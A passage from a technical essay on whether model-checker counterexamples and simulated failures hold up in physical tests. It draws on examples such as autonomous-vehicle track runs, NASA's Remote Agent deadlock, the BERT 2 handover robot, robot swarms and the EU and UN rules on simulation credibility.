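Fremont and colleagues measured the differences in two ways. The Skorokhod distance is the worst mismatch between two runs in either place or time. Let $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ be the car's position at time $t$ in each run, and let $r$ match every moment of the first run to a moment of the second without changing their order. Then

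$$d_S(x,y)=\inf_{r}\ \max\Big(\sup_t |r(t)-t|,\ \ \sup_t \lVert x(t)-y(r(t))\rVert\Big)$$

The first term is the largest shift in time, in seconds, and the second is the largest remaining gap between the positions, in metres. The distance uses the matching that minimizes the larger of the two, so one second counts as much as one metre.

Dynamic time warping gives an average instead. It treats each run as a list of recorded positions, pairs them up in order, and allows one position to have several partners. Among all such pairings it uses the one with the smallest total distance, $\pi$, and divides that total by the number of pairs:

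$$d_W(x,y)=\frac{1}{|\pi|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert$$

A single bad moment hardly affects this average, and neither does a delay.

The Skorokhod distance is more useful for safety. Suppose a simulated corridor robot has a reaction delay of 0.3 s and the physical robot has one of 0.5 s. They stop after 1.6 m and 2.0 m and are never more than 0.4 m apart, so the distance between the runs is 0.4. If the tester knew that the physical robot always stayed within 0.4 of the simulated one, the physical run would be guaranteed safe whenever the simulated run ended more than 0.4 m from a standing person. At a gap of 2.0 m, the simulated robot stops exactly 0.4 m short of the person, and the physical robot stops just as it reaches them.

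These are the averages for the four track runs:

| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, track to simulation | Time warping, between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

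(There was no test S3, so that label is probably a slip for S1 or M3.)

On average the real car was about a metre from its simulated counterpart, but at the worst moment the mismatch was 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The simulated margin never exceeded 3.45 m in the seven tests, which is far too small to guarantee anything when the mismatch can be this large. Fremont and colleagues also conclude that the simulator was faithful enough to produce similar behaviour but not to prove anything about the real car.

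Even repeated runs of the same simulation differed by up to 3.67 on average. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the timing of its messages. Fremont and colleagues suggest that tests which vary less in simulation may be easier to reproduce on the track. A crew could measure this variation by repeating each candidate test in the simulator before booking the track.

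### What a few runs can show

One collision shows that the car can hit the dummy, but testers need many more runs to establish how often this happens or that it has stopped happening.

Five unsafe runs out of eight is 62.5%, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 24.5% to 91.5%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about one in four to nine in ten. For the one unsafe run among the 15 predicted to be safe, the interval is 0.2% to 32%.

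The contrast between the two groups is firmer than either figure. If the six unsafe runs had fallen at random among the 23, at least five of them would have landed in the eight runs of predicted failures with a probability of

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}\binom{15}{1}+\binom{8}{6}\binom{15}{0}}{\binom{23}{6}}=\frac{868}{100{,}947}\approx 0.9\%$$

So the simulator's predictions were very probably informative about what happened on the track. The calculation behind this conclusion would not be possible without the marginal and safe tests. It treats all 23 runs as independent, which is a generous assumption because the eight runs of predicted failures came from two tests at one intersection.

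Clean runs establish surprisingly little. Setting the chance of missing a failure in $n$ runs, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives the highest failure rate that $n$ clean runs leave plausible, $1-0.05^{1/n}$:

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 (M1 and S2) | up to 78% |
| 4 | up to 53% |
| 5 (M2) | up to 45% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

A counterexample isn't necessarily spurious just because the car behaves well in four staged runs. The car could still fail in half of all such runs. A crew that ran F1 only once, for example, might have seen either the collision or the car passing more than 6 m from the dummy.

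The last row of the table also means that a team needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that has a 5% chance of occurring per run. At 10 to 15 minutes per run, that takes about 10 to 15 hours on the track. Few teams will spend that long on a single test, so rare failures are better reproduced in simulation, or in a bench test that forces the rare event to happen.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space One

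A rare failure in NASA's Remote Agent reached real hardware. Remote Agent was an AI system that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities without detailed commands from the ground. Its diagnosis program was called Livingstone, and another component, the executive, ran the plans as parallel tasks.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they checked part of the executive with SPIN in April and May 1997. They spent about 12 person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and another week checking it. They found five errors. One was a harmless inefficiency, and the other four arose when parallel tasks interrupted each other at unexpected moments. One of the counterexamples concerned a task that watches for faults and sleeps when there is nothing to do:

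1. The task checks the spacecraft's condition and finds nothing wrong.
2. It looks at a counter, sees that no event has arrived in the meantime, and gets ready to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, something breaks, and a signal arrives to report it.
4. The task goes to sleep anyway and misses the fault.

Havelund and colleagues proposed fixing the error by putting the counter check and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

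Two years later the Remote Agent flew on Deep Space One. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the agent took control on Monday 17 May 1999. By about seven the next morning, it had failed to switch off the ion engine as planned. Two tasks in the executive had stopped, each waiting for a signal from the other. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the team ended the experiment and found the cause, a missing critical section, that afternoon. Havelund and colleagues call the error "isomorphic" to the one in the 1997 counterexample.

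The error was in a different part of the executive, in code that the programmers wrote after the 1997 check ended. The model checker had found a pattern of failure that the programmers later repeated in this unchecked code, but it had not predicted this particular deadlock. An engineer who gets a counterexample like this should search the rest of the program for the same pattern, and search again whenever somebody adds code.

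The error never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level ground tests, during which the two tasks raced each other thousands of times. Even 2,000 races without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about 0.15% per race, but only under the test conditions. The order in which tasks run depends on what else the computer is doing, and in flight the deadlock happened within a day.

The ground tests also used a different file of asteroid targets from the one on the spacecraft. The team discovered this only later, when it traced why the planner's search had taken an unfamiliar course in flight. The planner still worked, and there is no sign that the file contributed to the deadlock. But the mismatch is a good reason to record software versions and data files for every physical run, as well as positions and speeds.

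Havelund and colleagues then tested whether model checking could have caught the error. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled those lines without being told what the first group suspected. By Sunday morning, Java PathFinder, which then translated Java programs into SPIN's language, had reported the deadlock. The test was not quite blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

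The engineers had also written a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because they thought it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. It did not recur in a new six-hour experiment on Friday, which met all the remaining objectives. Ordinary tests would have built confidence in the patch slowly, since the old code also passed them almost every time. A test that held one task at the critical moment, as Specula's agents did with the deadlock in libgomp, would probably have reproduced the failure every time and shown whether the patch prevented it.

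### How often a checker's trace reaches hardware

No published study appears to have taken a failure trace from a model checker, staged it on a physical robot or vehicle, and reported how often the failure recurred. Several studies cover part of the way:

| Study | Where the situation came from | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway study by Goyal and colleagues | Witness traces from a model checker | Simulator |
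| GoMentum study | Random search in simulation | Simulator and test track |
| Graebener's four-legged robots | Test strategies from a synthesis program | Physical robots |
| Remote Agent | Unplanned, although a model checker had found the same pattern | Spacecraft |

The physical runs in the e-puck experiments came before the model, so they didn't replay a counterexample from it. The handover robot is one of the closest cases to such a replay, because it has been through model checking, simulation and physical experiments. Fisher and co-authors combined model checking with flight simulation to gather evidence for certifying unmanned aircraft.

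A small project came close to trying the last step. In *Test Design Based on Model Mismatch for Controlled Systems*, Winqvist (2018) planned to use model checking to generate tests for a miniature self-parking system. Its controller came from a formal model that divides the car's surroundings into five cells. Winqvist intended to find the moves between cells that small errors in the model were most likely to spoil, then make the car repeat them.

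To do this, Winqvist adapted a shortest-path algorithm to choose when to tell the car to park. In simulation, this produced the chosen move more often than random signals did. The project ran out of time before producing an executable test. The idea still seems good for anybody who can do only a few physical runs, because it focuses those runs on the places where the model is most likely to be wrong.

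The shortage of cases probably has more to do with the resources required than with any difficulty of principle. The same team would need a formal model, a simulator that matches the track, and a crew with a dummy and a vehicle. Companies may also have done this without publishing it. For now, the evidence for the whole procedure has to be pieced together from separate studies. In the first motorway study, simulation realised 81 of 144 traces from a model checker, and at GoMentum five of eight track runs of simulated failures were unsafe. The two fractions should not be multiplied, because they come from different vehicles, scenarios and definitions of success.

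### What regulators require of simulations

Vehicle regulators face a similar problem because manufacturers want to use simulated runs as evidence of safety. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation, track tests and drives on public roads, but approval may not rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

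The track tests include a pedestrian dummy crossing the lane at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and an obstacle that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves around it. The authority chooses the combinations of speeds, positions and other values, and must record them so that someone else could repeat the test. It can also ask for additional scenarios within the conditions the vehicle is designed for. One of these could come from a counterexample, though the test requirements don't oblige anyone to look for one.

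The regulation also has a part on the credibility of virtual tools, which names five properties to assess:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces the target data.
- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** how well it suits the vehicle and the conditions under assessment.

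The assessment defines an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the tool, rather than simply passing or failing it. The GoMentum simulator might well have qualified for choosing track tests, since 19 of the 23 track runs gave the same verdict as the simulation. It would have been much harder to justify as a replacement for track tests, because the simulated and real trajectories were up to 11 metres or seconds apart. The European Commission's research centre offers further guidance on assessing credibility in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues.

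Similar requirements now exist worldwide. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Some countries, including Canada, still have to write them into national law, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

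In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, one of the chairs of the group that drafted the UN rules said the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

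According to a drafting proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor may run tests to confirm the claims in a manufacturer's safety case, and may run them in simulation if they fall within the scope and capability of the tools. The tests can also go beyond the conditions for which the vehicle is designed. A manufacturer whose safety case relies on a formal model should therefore expect an assessor to test the model's assumptions, such as the lock on the corridor door.

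Regulators have not settled how closely a simulation must match reality before it can replace a physical test in other UN vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a workshop on this question, the unresolved issues included credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, and the participants proposed to meet again in January.

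## Finding the cause when the model and the test disagree

Suppose a crew stages the corridor counterexample with a gap of 2.1 m, and the robot stops in front of the person. Either the model or the test may be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers training robots in simulation, advises engineers to identify how the simulation differs from reality before they change anything, because each kind of difference has its own remedy.

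Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish between false alarms, where a simulator shows failures that never occur in reality, and false confidence, where it misses failures that do. A formal model can produce both, and an engineer needs to ask questions in a different order for each.

### When a predicted failure does not appear

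1. Did the run match the scenario? The recording shows the gap and the robot's speed when the person stepped out. In the first motorway study, 63 of 144 scenarios never took place as planned, so this is a common explanation.
2. Did the test measure the same property? A monitor that tracks the distance between two centres can miss a robot that stops on somebody's foot. *Physical AI* recommends comparing the simulator's definition of success with physical outcomes.
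3. Did the assumptions about timing and sensing hold? If the crew measures a reaction delay of 0.3 s, the corridor counterexample, with its delay of 1.0 s, belongs to a slower robot.
4. Is the failure merely rare? If chance still plays a part, the crew repeats the run or forces the rare event, for example by delaying the sensor's signal.
5. Is the trace spurious? Someone compares it with the recording, the code and the design, one state at a time, and looks for the first step that the real system can't take. Abstraction refinement makes the same comparison automatically, but only against a more detailed model.

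The crew can usually answer the first two questions from the recording it already has. The third needs a bench measurement, and the fourth may need dozens of runs. "Spurious" comes last because after that verdict somebody will edit the model to exclude the trace. If the failure was real but rare, the edit will hide it from every later check.

The third question is close to what *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls validation, which means checking whether the conditions under which engineers verified a property still hold in the experiment. The sensors are a sensible place to start. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares tests in simulation, in two setups that mix real and virtual equipment, and in the real world. It found that differences in perception changed the vehicles'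 behaviour more than differences in steering, braking and acceleration did.

### When a failure appears only in the test

1. Check that it happened. A camera can lose a robot, and a simulator can report a contact that its own physics caused.
2. Compare the situation with the environment model. If the person stepped out at 1.5 m, the door should have been locked. Either the crew made a mistake or the lock doesn't work.
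3. Check that the property covers the failure. The original corridor property misses a robot that jumps over cell 6 between two steps.
4. Replay the recording in the model. Translate it into the model's variables and find the first state that the model does not allow, as Specula's agents do with recordings of software.
5. If the model allows the whole run, suspect the search. A bounded check may have stopped too early, or the checker may have a bug.

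The fourth step often leads straight to the cause. Take the corridor robot with the fast sensor, which the checker approved although real brakes leave it no margin. If it touches the person in a test with a gap of 2.0 m, the recording, rounded down to whole cells, looks like this beside the model's run:

| Time after the person enters | Recording | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (2,2,1,1) | (2,2,1,1) |
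| 0.5 s | (4,2,1,1) | (4,1,1,1) |
| 1.0 s | (5,1,1,1) | (5,0,1,1) |
| 1.5 s | (6,0,1,1) | (5,0,1,1) |

The two runs first diverge at 0.5 s, one second before the collision at 1.5 s. Their positions still match at that point, but their speeds differ because the model has already reduced the speed by one unit, while the real brakes have only begun to act. The error is therefore in the braking rule, and the sensor and door do not need checking.

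### The handover robot

The most complete published example of this kind of diagnosis is the 2020 journal version of the handover study by Webster and colleagues. Their robot, the humanoid torso BERT 2, should let go of an object only if its gaze, hand-location and pressure sensors all indicate that the person is ready. They set two targets for the rate of successful handovers, 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

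They began with the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Nobody had measured the sensors' accuracy, so they guessed that each reading was right 95% of the time. They also assumed that the person did everything correctly. PRISM computed a success rate of 99.9995%.

The simulator, which ran the robot's real code, gave a different result. The object sometimes fell out of the robot's hand, a possibility nobody had considered. The simulator's monitor also needed fixing. It started checking only once all three sensors had given the right reading, so it would have missed an object dropped before then. With a monitor that started when the robot grasped the object, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded.

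Before inviting volunteers, the team had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, a much lower rate than the 20% in the simulator. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The team reviewed the videos and logs of the 12 failures. In seven, the pressure sensor had missed the person's pull. In three, the robot had misjudged where the hand was, and in two, it had dropped the object.

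They then corrected the PRISM model step by step:

| Version of the model | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor accuracy, no dropped objects | 99.9995% |
| Sensor failure rates from the trials, applied to every reading | 99.9995% |
| The same rates, applied once per handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped objects added, at 2% | 88.2% |
| Motion-planning failures added, at 0.2% | 88.0% |

Better numbers alone barely changed the model's results. The model let the robot take repeated readings for up to 100 seconds and treated each one as independent of the others. With a miss rate of 7.1%, three misses in a row have a probability of only about 0.04%, so the modelled robot nearly always succeeded. In the trials, the pressure sensor missed people who pulled more gently. Someone who pulls gently will probably still be doing so at the next reading, so that reading will probably fail too. The neural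 network in the corridor raised the same problem of readings that fail together.

The three location errors instead occurred because the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object and reported it in the wrong place, so a second reading might well have been right. This difference from the pressure errors matters for the repair, but the corrected model cannot represent it because it treats both sensors alike. If retrying fixed every location error but no pressure errors, the success rate would rise to about 91%, still below the factory target.

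Webster and colleagues also had to tune the simulator. They replaced default values for the object's inertia, the materials and the robot's joints with realistic ones, and made the simulated tracker misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. They could not extract the volunteers' exact pulling forces from the recordings, so they lowered the simulator's minimum force by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1, until the sensor missed about as often as in the trials. In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of handovers succeeded.

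That last adjustment reproduces the number of misses but does not establish how hard people pull. An engineer could not use this simulator to predict how much a more sensitive pressure sensor would help, because that depends on the pulling force.

### A crash in one run out of 500

One of the 500 simulations returned no verdict. The robot's control program had crashed because its motion planner did not respond in time, and the program had no code to handle the timeout. The PRISM model had no motion planner at the time, so the checker could not have found the crash. The volunteers never saw it either. At a rate of one in 500, a crash has only an 18% chance of occurring in 100 trials.

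The 500 simulations take about 69 seconds each, so running them one after another would take less than ten hours. Few laboratories could run 500 trials with people.

Webster and colleagues accept that the crash may never occur on the real robot, since the simulation loads the computer differently. They kept the crash in their estimates to be cautious. The missing error handling is a flaw in the code and is worth fixing however often the crash occurs.

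### Agreement that is partly built in

The study's final figures were 88.0% from the checker, 87.8% from the simulator and 88.0% from the trials. Webster and colleagues summarise these as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but the ±0.1% is only the spread between the three figures. The 95% confidence interval for 88 successes in 100 trials runs from about 80% to 94%.

The close match is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lambertenghi and colleagues keep real-world data that went into building a simulation apart from real-world data used to evaluate it. Here the same 100 trials did both jobs. PRISM's final figure is simply this product:

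$$0.98 \times \frac{91}{98} \times \frac{95}{98} \times 0.998 \approx 0.880$$

The first three factors are the shares of trials in which the robot kept hold of the object, the pressure sensor worked and the location was right. Because these shares come from the trials, their product, 88.2%, could hardly have been different. The last factor, for the motion planner, lowers the figure to 88.0%, but the motion planner never failed in the trials, so the exact match is a coincidence.

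One rate, the drop rate, did have an independent check. The robot dropped the object in 3 of the 100 runs without people and in 2 of the 100 with them. Using the 3% from the runs without people in the product gives a prediction of 87.1%, which is still close.

Webster and colleagues concede that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. They argue that agreement from the other methods raises confidence in the trials and in the conclusion that the robot meets the laboratory target but not the factory one. This argument is fairly weak, because they had adjusted the other two methods to fit, and the interval from 80% to 94% is already enough to judge both targets. The disagreements are a much better argument for the approach. Before any adjustment, the three methods gave 100%, 80% and 88%, and working out why they differed exposed the dropped objects, the faulty sensor rule and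 the crash.

They also state several limits themselves. The match in the overall rate flatters the simulator, because the individual failure rates were further off: location errors came to 4.2% in simulation and 3.1% in the trials. Rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Agreement on one requirement doesn't carry over to the rest, and their other requirements show how far apart the methods could still be:

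- The robot should hand over the object if the person is ready. It failed to do so in 10 of 98 trials and in none of 446 simulations. The simulator's monitor took "ready" to mean that the sensors reported the person as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a violation.
- The robot should start at restricted speed. It broke this rule in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations, but the PRISM model had no speeds in it.
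- The robot's hand should move slowly within 10 cm of the person. It did so in all 90 trials that tested the rule. No simulation brought the two that close together.

This weakness is common in the field. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both perception and safety outcomes.

If the methods still disagree after several rounds, Webster and colleagues suggest accepting only the conclusion that all of the methods support. With estimates of 92%, 98% and 93%, that would be "92% or greater". But the true value could still be below 92%, particularly if all three methods leave out the same failure.

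A better test would be to write down the prediction and then run new trials. If the true rate is 88%, another 100 trials should give between about 81 and 94 successes. The existing data allow a rough version of this test. The first five volunteers completed 43 of their 50 handovers, so a model fitted to them would have predicted 86% for the other five, who completed 45 of 50 (90%). That model would have predicted the overall rate reasonably well but not the individual failures, since both dropped objects occurred with the first five volunteers.

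Two of the ten volunteers also accounted for seven of the 12 failures. All ten had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, so untrained people might get a very different result. The most demanding test would change something on purpose, such as asking people to pull gently, and compare the predicted fall in the success rate with the actual one.

### A swarm in a cloakroom

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to five robots that fetch coats and bags in a cloakroom. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and an amber zone around it should stay nearly empty. The team ran 1,000 simple simulations and ten detailed ones, and built PRISM models from the averaged results. In one counterexample, a robot is in the red zone about 11 seconds after the start.

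Five physical trials followed, each lasting 200 seconds like the simulations. Robots entered the red zone in both, but stayed longer in reality:

| Average time per run | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The team did not tune the simulation to these trials, so the comparison is fairer than the final one for BERT 2. The simulation predicted the verdict correctly, but its durations were off by a factor of up to four. The verdict was easy to predict, because the robots wander at random and nothing in their programs keeps them away from the exit. PRISM adds little independent support, because its models came from the simulations.

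Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the random movement and to small inaccuracies that build up over a run. The measuring equipment may also have contributed. Robots disappeared from the cameras' view when they drove under the carriers they were meant to lift, and position data were available only 79% to 90% of the time. One robot went unseen for 22.8 seconds. The team used the nearest available sample for each second, so a robot that disappeared inside a zone could be counted as being there after it had left. Whichever explanation is right, the team's proposed remedy is the same, a radio beacon at the fire exit and robots that avoid it.

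### Five robots crossing a room

*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) provides a sharper comparison. Timed Rebeca is a language for modelling programs that exchange messages over time, and ROS 2 is a widely used software framework for robots. Five robots cross a room on intersecting paths, each using a laser scanner to look for obstacles. The model divides the room into cells 25.5 cm wide.

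The model can be trusted only if a robot takes longer than two scans to cross a cell. With a scan every 100 milliseconds, this limits the speed to 1.275 m/s. With one every 140 milliseconds, the limit is 0.91 m/s. Trinh and colleagues checked six configurations and ran each five times in a ROS 2 simulation:

| Configuration | Checker's result | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three with mixed speeds of 0.3 to 0.9 m/s, fast scanner | No collision | 0 of 15 |
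| All robots at 0.9 m/s, slow scanner | Collision | 3 of 5 |
| All robots at 0.5 m/s with equal waiting times, fast scanner | Collision | 2 of 5 |
| Speeds of 0.6 to 1.0 m/s, slow scanner | Collision | 5 of 5 |

If the checker's results were unrelated to the outcomes of the runs, the chance of all ten failures falling in the last three rows would be about one in 10,000. The 15 runs without a failure are much weaker support for the "no collision" results, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

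The robots at 0.5 m/s were well within the speed limit. They collided because they all moved and waited in step and kept meeting at the crossings. At a failure rate of two in five, a tester who ran this configuration twice would have a 36% chance of seeing no failure. As Trinh and colleagues point out, the checker proves that a collision can happen, not that it happens every time. The counts also record only that a run failed, not whether the robots met in the way the checker's trace describes.

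Some of this agreement also comes from how the team built the two programs. They adjusted the model's level of detail until it behaved like the ROS 2 code in selected scenarios, and they gave both the same methods for finding paths and avoiding obstacles. Webster and colleagues warn that two techniques applied to one model share its errors, and two programs written to mirror each other carry a similar risk. The ROS 2 runs also used artificial laser scans and no physical robots. The study is good evidence that a model made of discrete cells and steps can preserve the collisions of a continuous simulation, but it doesn't show whether real wheels and scanners would behave the same way.

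### What to repair

| What the engineer finds | What to repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The real system does something the model rules out, or can't do something the model allows | The model | PRISM's BERT 2 never dropped anything |
| Two monitors disagree about the same recording | The property, or the monitor that got it wrong | "Ready" meant "the sensors report that the person is ready" |
| The run missed the scenario, or the recording has gaps | The test rig | Cameras lost the cloakroom robots under the carriers |
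| The run is valid and the outcome is harmful | The system | BERT 2 moved too fast at the start |

A repair to the model needs evidence beyond the disagreement, because it's easy to change a number until the model and the test agree, and often several different changes would produce that agreement. For BERT 2's grip, the team took the better approach of measuring the real rate in a separate test before trusting either the model or the original test. After the repair, the engineer should rerun every earlier check, including those that passed.

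Sometimes two repairs are needed. In the corridor, the model's braking rule is too optimistic, and correcting it will probably show that the robot with the fast sensor has no margin. The engineer then has to change the robot as well.

### Acting on a failure that nobody has reproduced

A team can go through all five questions and still have a counterexample that it has neither reproduced nor shown to be spurious. Whether to change the design then depends on how bad the outcome would be, how often the situation will arise, and what the change costs.

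Passing every test may be weak evidence that a system is safe in daily use. Suppose the corridor robot passes 100 staged runs, and in service a person steps out in front of it ten times a day. Its failure rate could still plausibly be 3%, which would mean a collision about every three days.

Reading the code can sometimes replace a reproduction. When Havelund and colleagues checked NASA's Remote Agent in 1997, they simplified the program informally, without proof that the model was faithful. But every error they found in the model was also in the code, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. For a fault in how tasks take turns, a programmer can follow the trace line by line and confirm that nothing in the code prevents the fault. Adding a critical section to fix it also takes little effort compared with the harm of losing control of a spacecraft.

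A patch can also do harm, so the mission's managers had reason to hold it back while the spacecraft was in flight. It would have been easy to justify two years earlier, when the spacecraft was still on the ground. It makes sense to settle doubtful counterexamples while changes are still easy to make.

The best changes work whichever explanation is right. If the corridor robot slows to 1 m/s before it reaches the door, it needs 1.25 m to stop even with a reaction delay of 1.0 s, and the door locks at 2.0 m. Slowing down adds a few seconds to each trip, but the crew no longer has to know whether the sensor is as slow as it is in the model.
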